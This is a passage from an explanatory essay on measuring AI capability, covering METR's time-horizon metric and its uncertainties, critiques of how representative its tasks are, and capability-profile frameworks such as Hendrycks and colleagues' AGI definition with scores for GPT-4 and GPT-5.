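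The company reported that by mid-August its median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile were spending more than $7,000. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers handed over very little high-level planning to the agents.

Whether this amounts to an intern is debatable, because the definition doesn't specify a success rate, a length of task or how much help is allowed. Readers could regard an intervention every few hours as ordinary supervision or as a sign that the system can't do the task. OpenAI wrote the definition, held the data and judged the result. The 2028 goal has a clearer boundary, since outsiders could at least ask who chooses the research questions.

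The evidence behind the memorable label "intern" was hard to restate accurately. OpenAI wrote that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of *effort* for every workday of human labour. Kahn opened by describing this as more than three days of research *output*, a much stronger claim.

### METR's time horizon

A continuous measure avoids the question of where to put the steps. The best-known one is the 50 percent *time horizon*, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

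METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It runs the model six times on every task, then fits a curve relating success to task length. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the time horizon, the curve can be written as

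probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half, whatever *k* is. The horizon for 80 percent success is shorter. If *k* were 1, it would be a quarter of *h*.

In March 2025 the best model's 50 percent time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable.

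The measure distinguishes systems that a coarse scale would group together. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5 about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours. The measure also makes forecasts easy to check. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, and Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to that forecast, though METR had made its tasks harder since.

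Time horizons have become harder for METR to measure because it needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail, and those tasks now take people days. METR had few such tasks and had often guessed how long people need for them. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers about 13 months of progress. In May 2026 METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

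With so few hard tasks left, small decisions began to affect the measurements. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, lowering some by up to 20 percent. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

The November update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which have no automatic test of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, but they graded newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. So METR has gone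 back to a few named grades for work that requires judgement.

Two analysts using the same data could agree on how fast AI was improving and still give the same model very different time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

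Equal percentage increases in the time horizon aren't equal improvements in capability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. Time horizons can still be used to rank models, which is all AGI levels do.

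A bigger dispute concerns what the tasks represent. METR's tasks are self-contained, mostly software work that a computer can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work inside the companies. At 80 percent success, the horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam used horizons that others had extrapolated from an index of general capability, not METR's own measurements.

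Other evidence suggests the gap is real. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index.

Newcomers remember the number but often misunderstand it. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works alone for 27 hours. It also doesn't mean that AI can do any 27-hour job. The headline *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) leaves out both the kind of work and the success rate.

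The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes how optimists use METR's chart to argue that AGI is close, while people worried about safety use it as evidence of coming catastrophe. The writer Derek Thompson suggests that when a measure becomes a meme, "it gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision".

### A profile in place of a level

A time horizon measures ability in very fine steps, but only for a narrow range of work. A capability profile covers a wide range by reporting each ability separately, and two groups have proposed a standard list of abilities.

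The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues lists ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses), problem solving and social cognition. Under this framework, researchers first run the AI system on many private tests of each ability, then give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults, and finally work out where the system falls in the range of human results for each ability.

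A representative sample sets a lower standard than the skilled adults Morris and colleagues use for their scale, so a percentile in one group isn't equivalent to the same percentile in the other.

In March 2026, Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities where existing tests had the largest gaps. Until researchers agree on such tests, two people could accept the whole framework and still rate the same AI system differently on half of its abilities.

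Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went further and published scores. By their definition, an AGI is at least as versatile and as proficient at mental work as a well-educated adult. They took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used psychological model of human intelligence, and gave each ability 10 percentage points. A system with all 100 is an AGI. These were the scores as of October 2025:

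| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores predate all 2026 models, including Astra. They distinguish between two systems that were both at the Emerging level, and show where the newer one improved and where it didn't.

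GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model couldn't score higher there even by proving a famous theorem. This fits the definition, which requires only the ability of a well-educated adult, but it makes the score a poor measure of how far a system surpasses people.

The fixed tests and the specific comparison group help people agree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, rates this kind of definition highly on both. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether performing well when prompted is enough. The answer could change the result for a model like Astra, whose score on unfamiliar games depended heavily on the software around it.

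Equal weights are a convention too. They favour breadth, but someone who thought a system's weakest ability limited all the others would use the lowest score instead of the sum. GPT-5 would then get 0, because it couldn't store long-term memories.

After a score of 57 percent, the remaining 43 points could take much more or much less work than the first 57, but a newcomer will probably take the score to mean "57 percent of the way to AGI". A system with full marks on everything except storing memories would score 90 and might still forget each day's work. Giving the ten separate results would prevent this misreading, but few people could recite them, while "57 percent" is easy to repeat.

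### Levels as labels for finer measures

A defender of coarse scales can accept all these measures and keep the levels as names for ranges of values, like the colours on the Torino asteroid scale. People could still say "Competent" or "Expert" in conversation and look up the underlying number when they needed more detail.

The AI Futures Project has tried something similar by estimating which time horizon would correspond to Automated Coder. In April 2026 one of its forecasters cut the estimate from three years of human work to one. An imprecise boundary matters little when the underlying measure rises quickly. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, so if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the change moves the date when AI reaches the boundary by less than six months.

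A capability level may also match no value of the measure used to track it. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, thought it unclear what time horizon corresponded to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. AI might complete longer and longer tidy software tasks and still be unable to replace a team of engineers.

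Labels are harder to attach to a profile, because ten separate results have no single order to divide into levels. The invented system with ten abilities fitted three different levels, depending on the rule. Anyone who uses a level to summarise a profile therefore has to publish the rule with the result, for example "Competent on nine of ten abilities, weakest at memory, tested in November 2026". Another expert could then check the details, though a newcomer may remember only "Competent".
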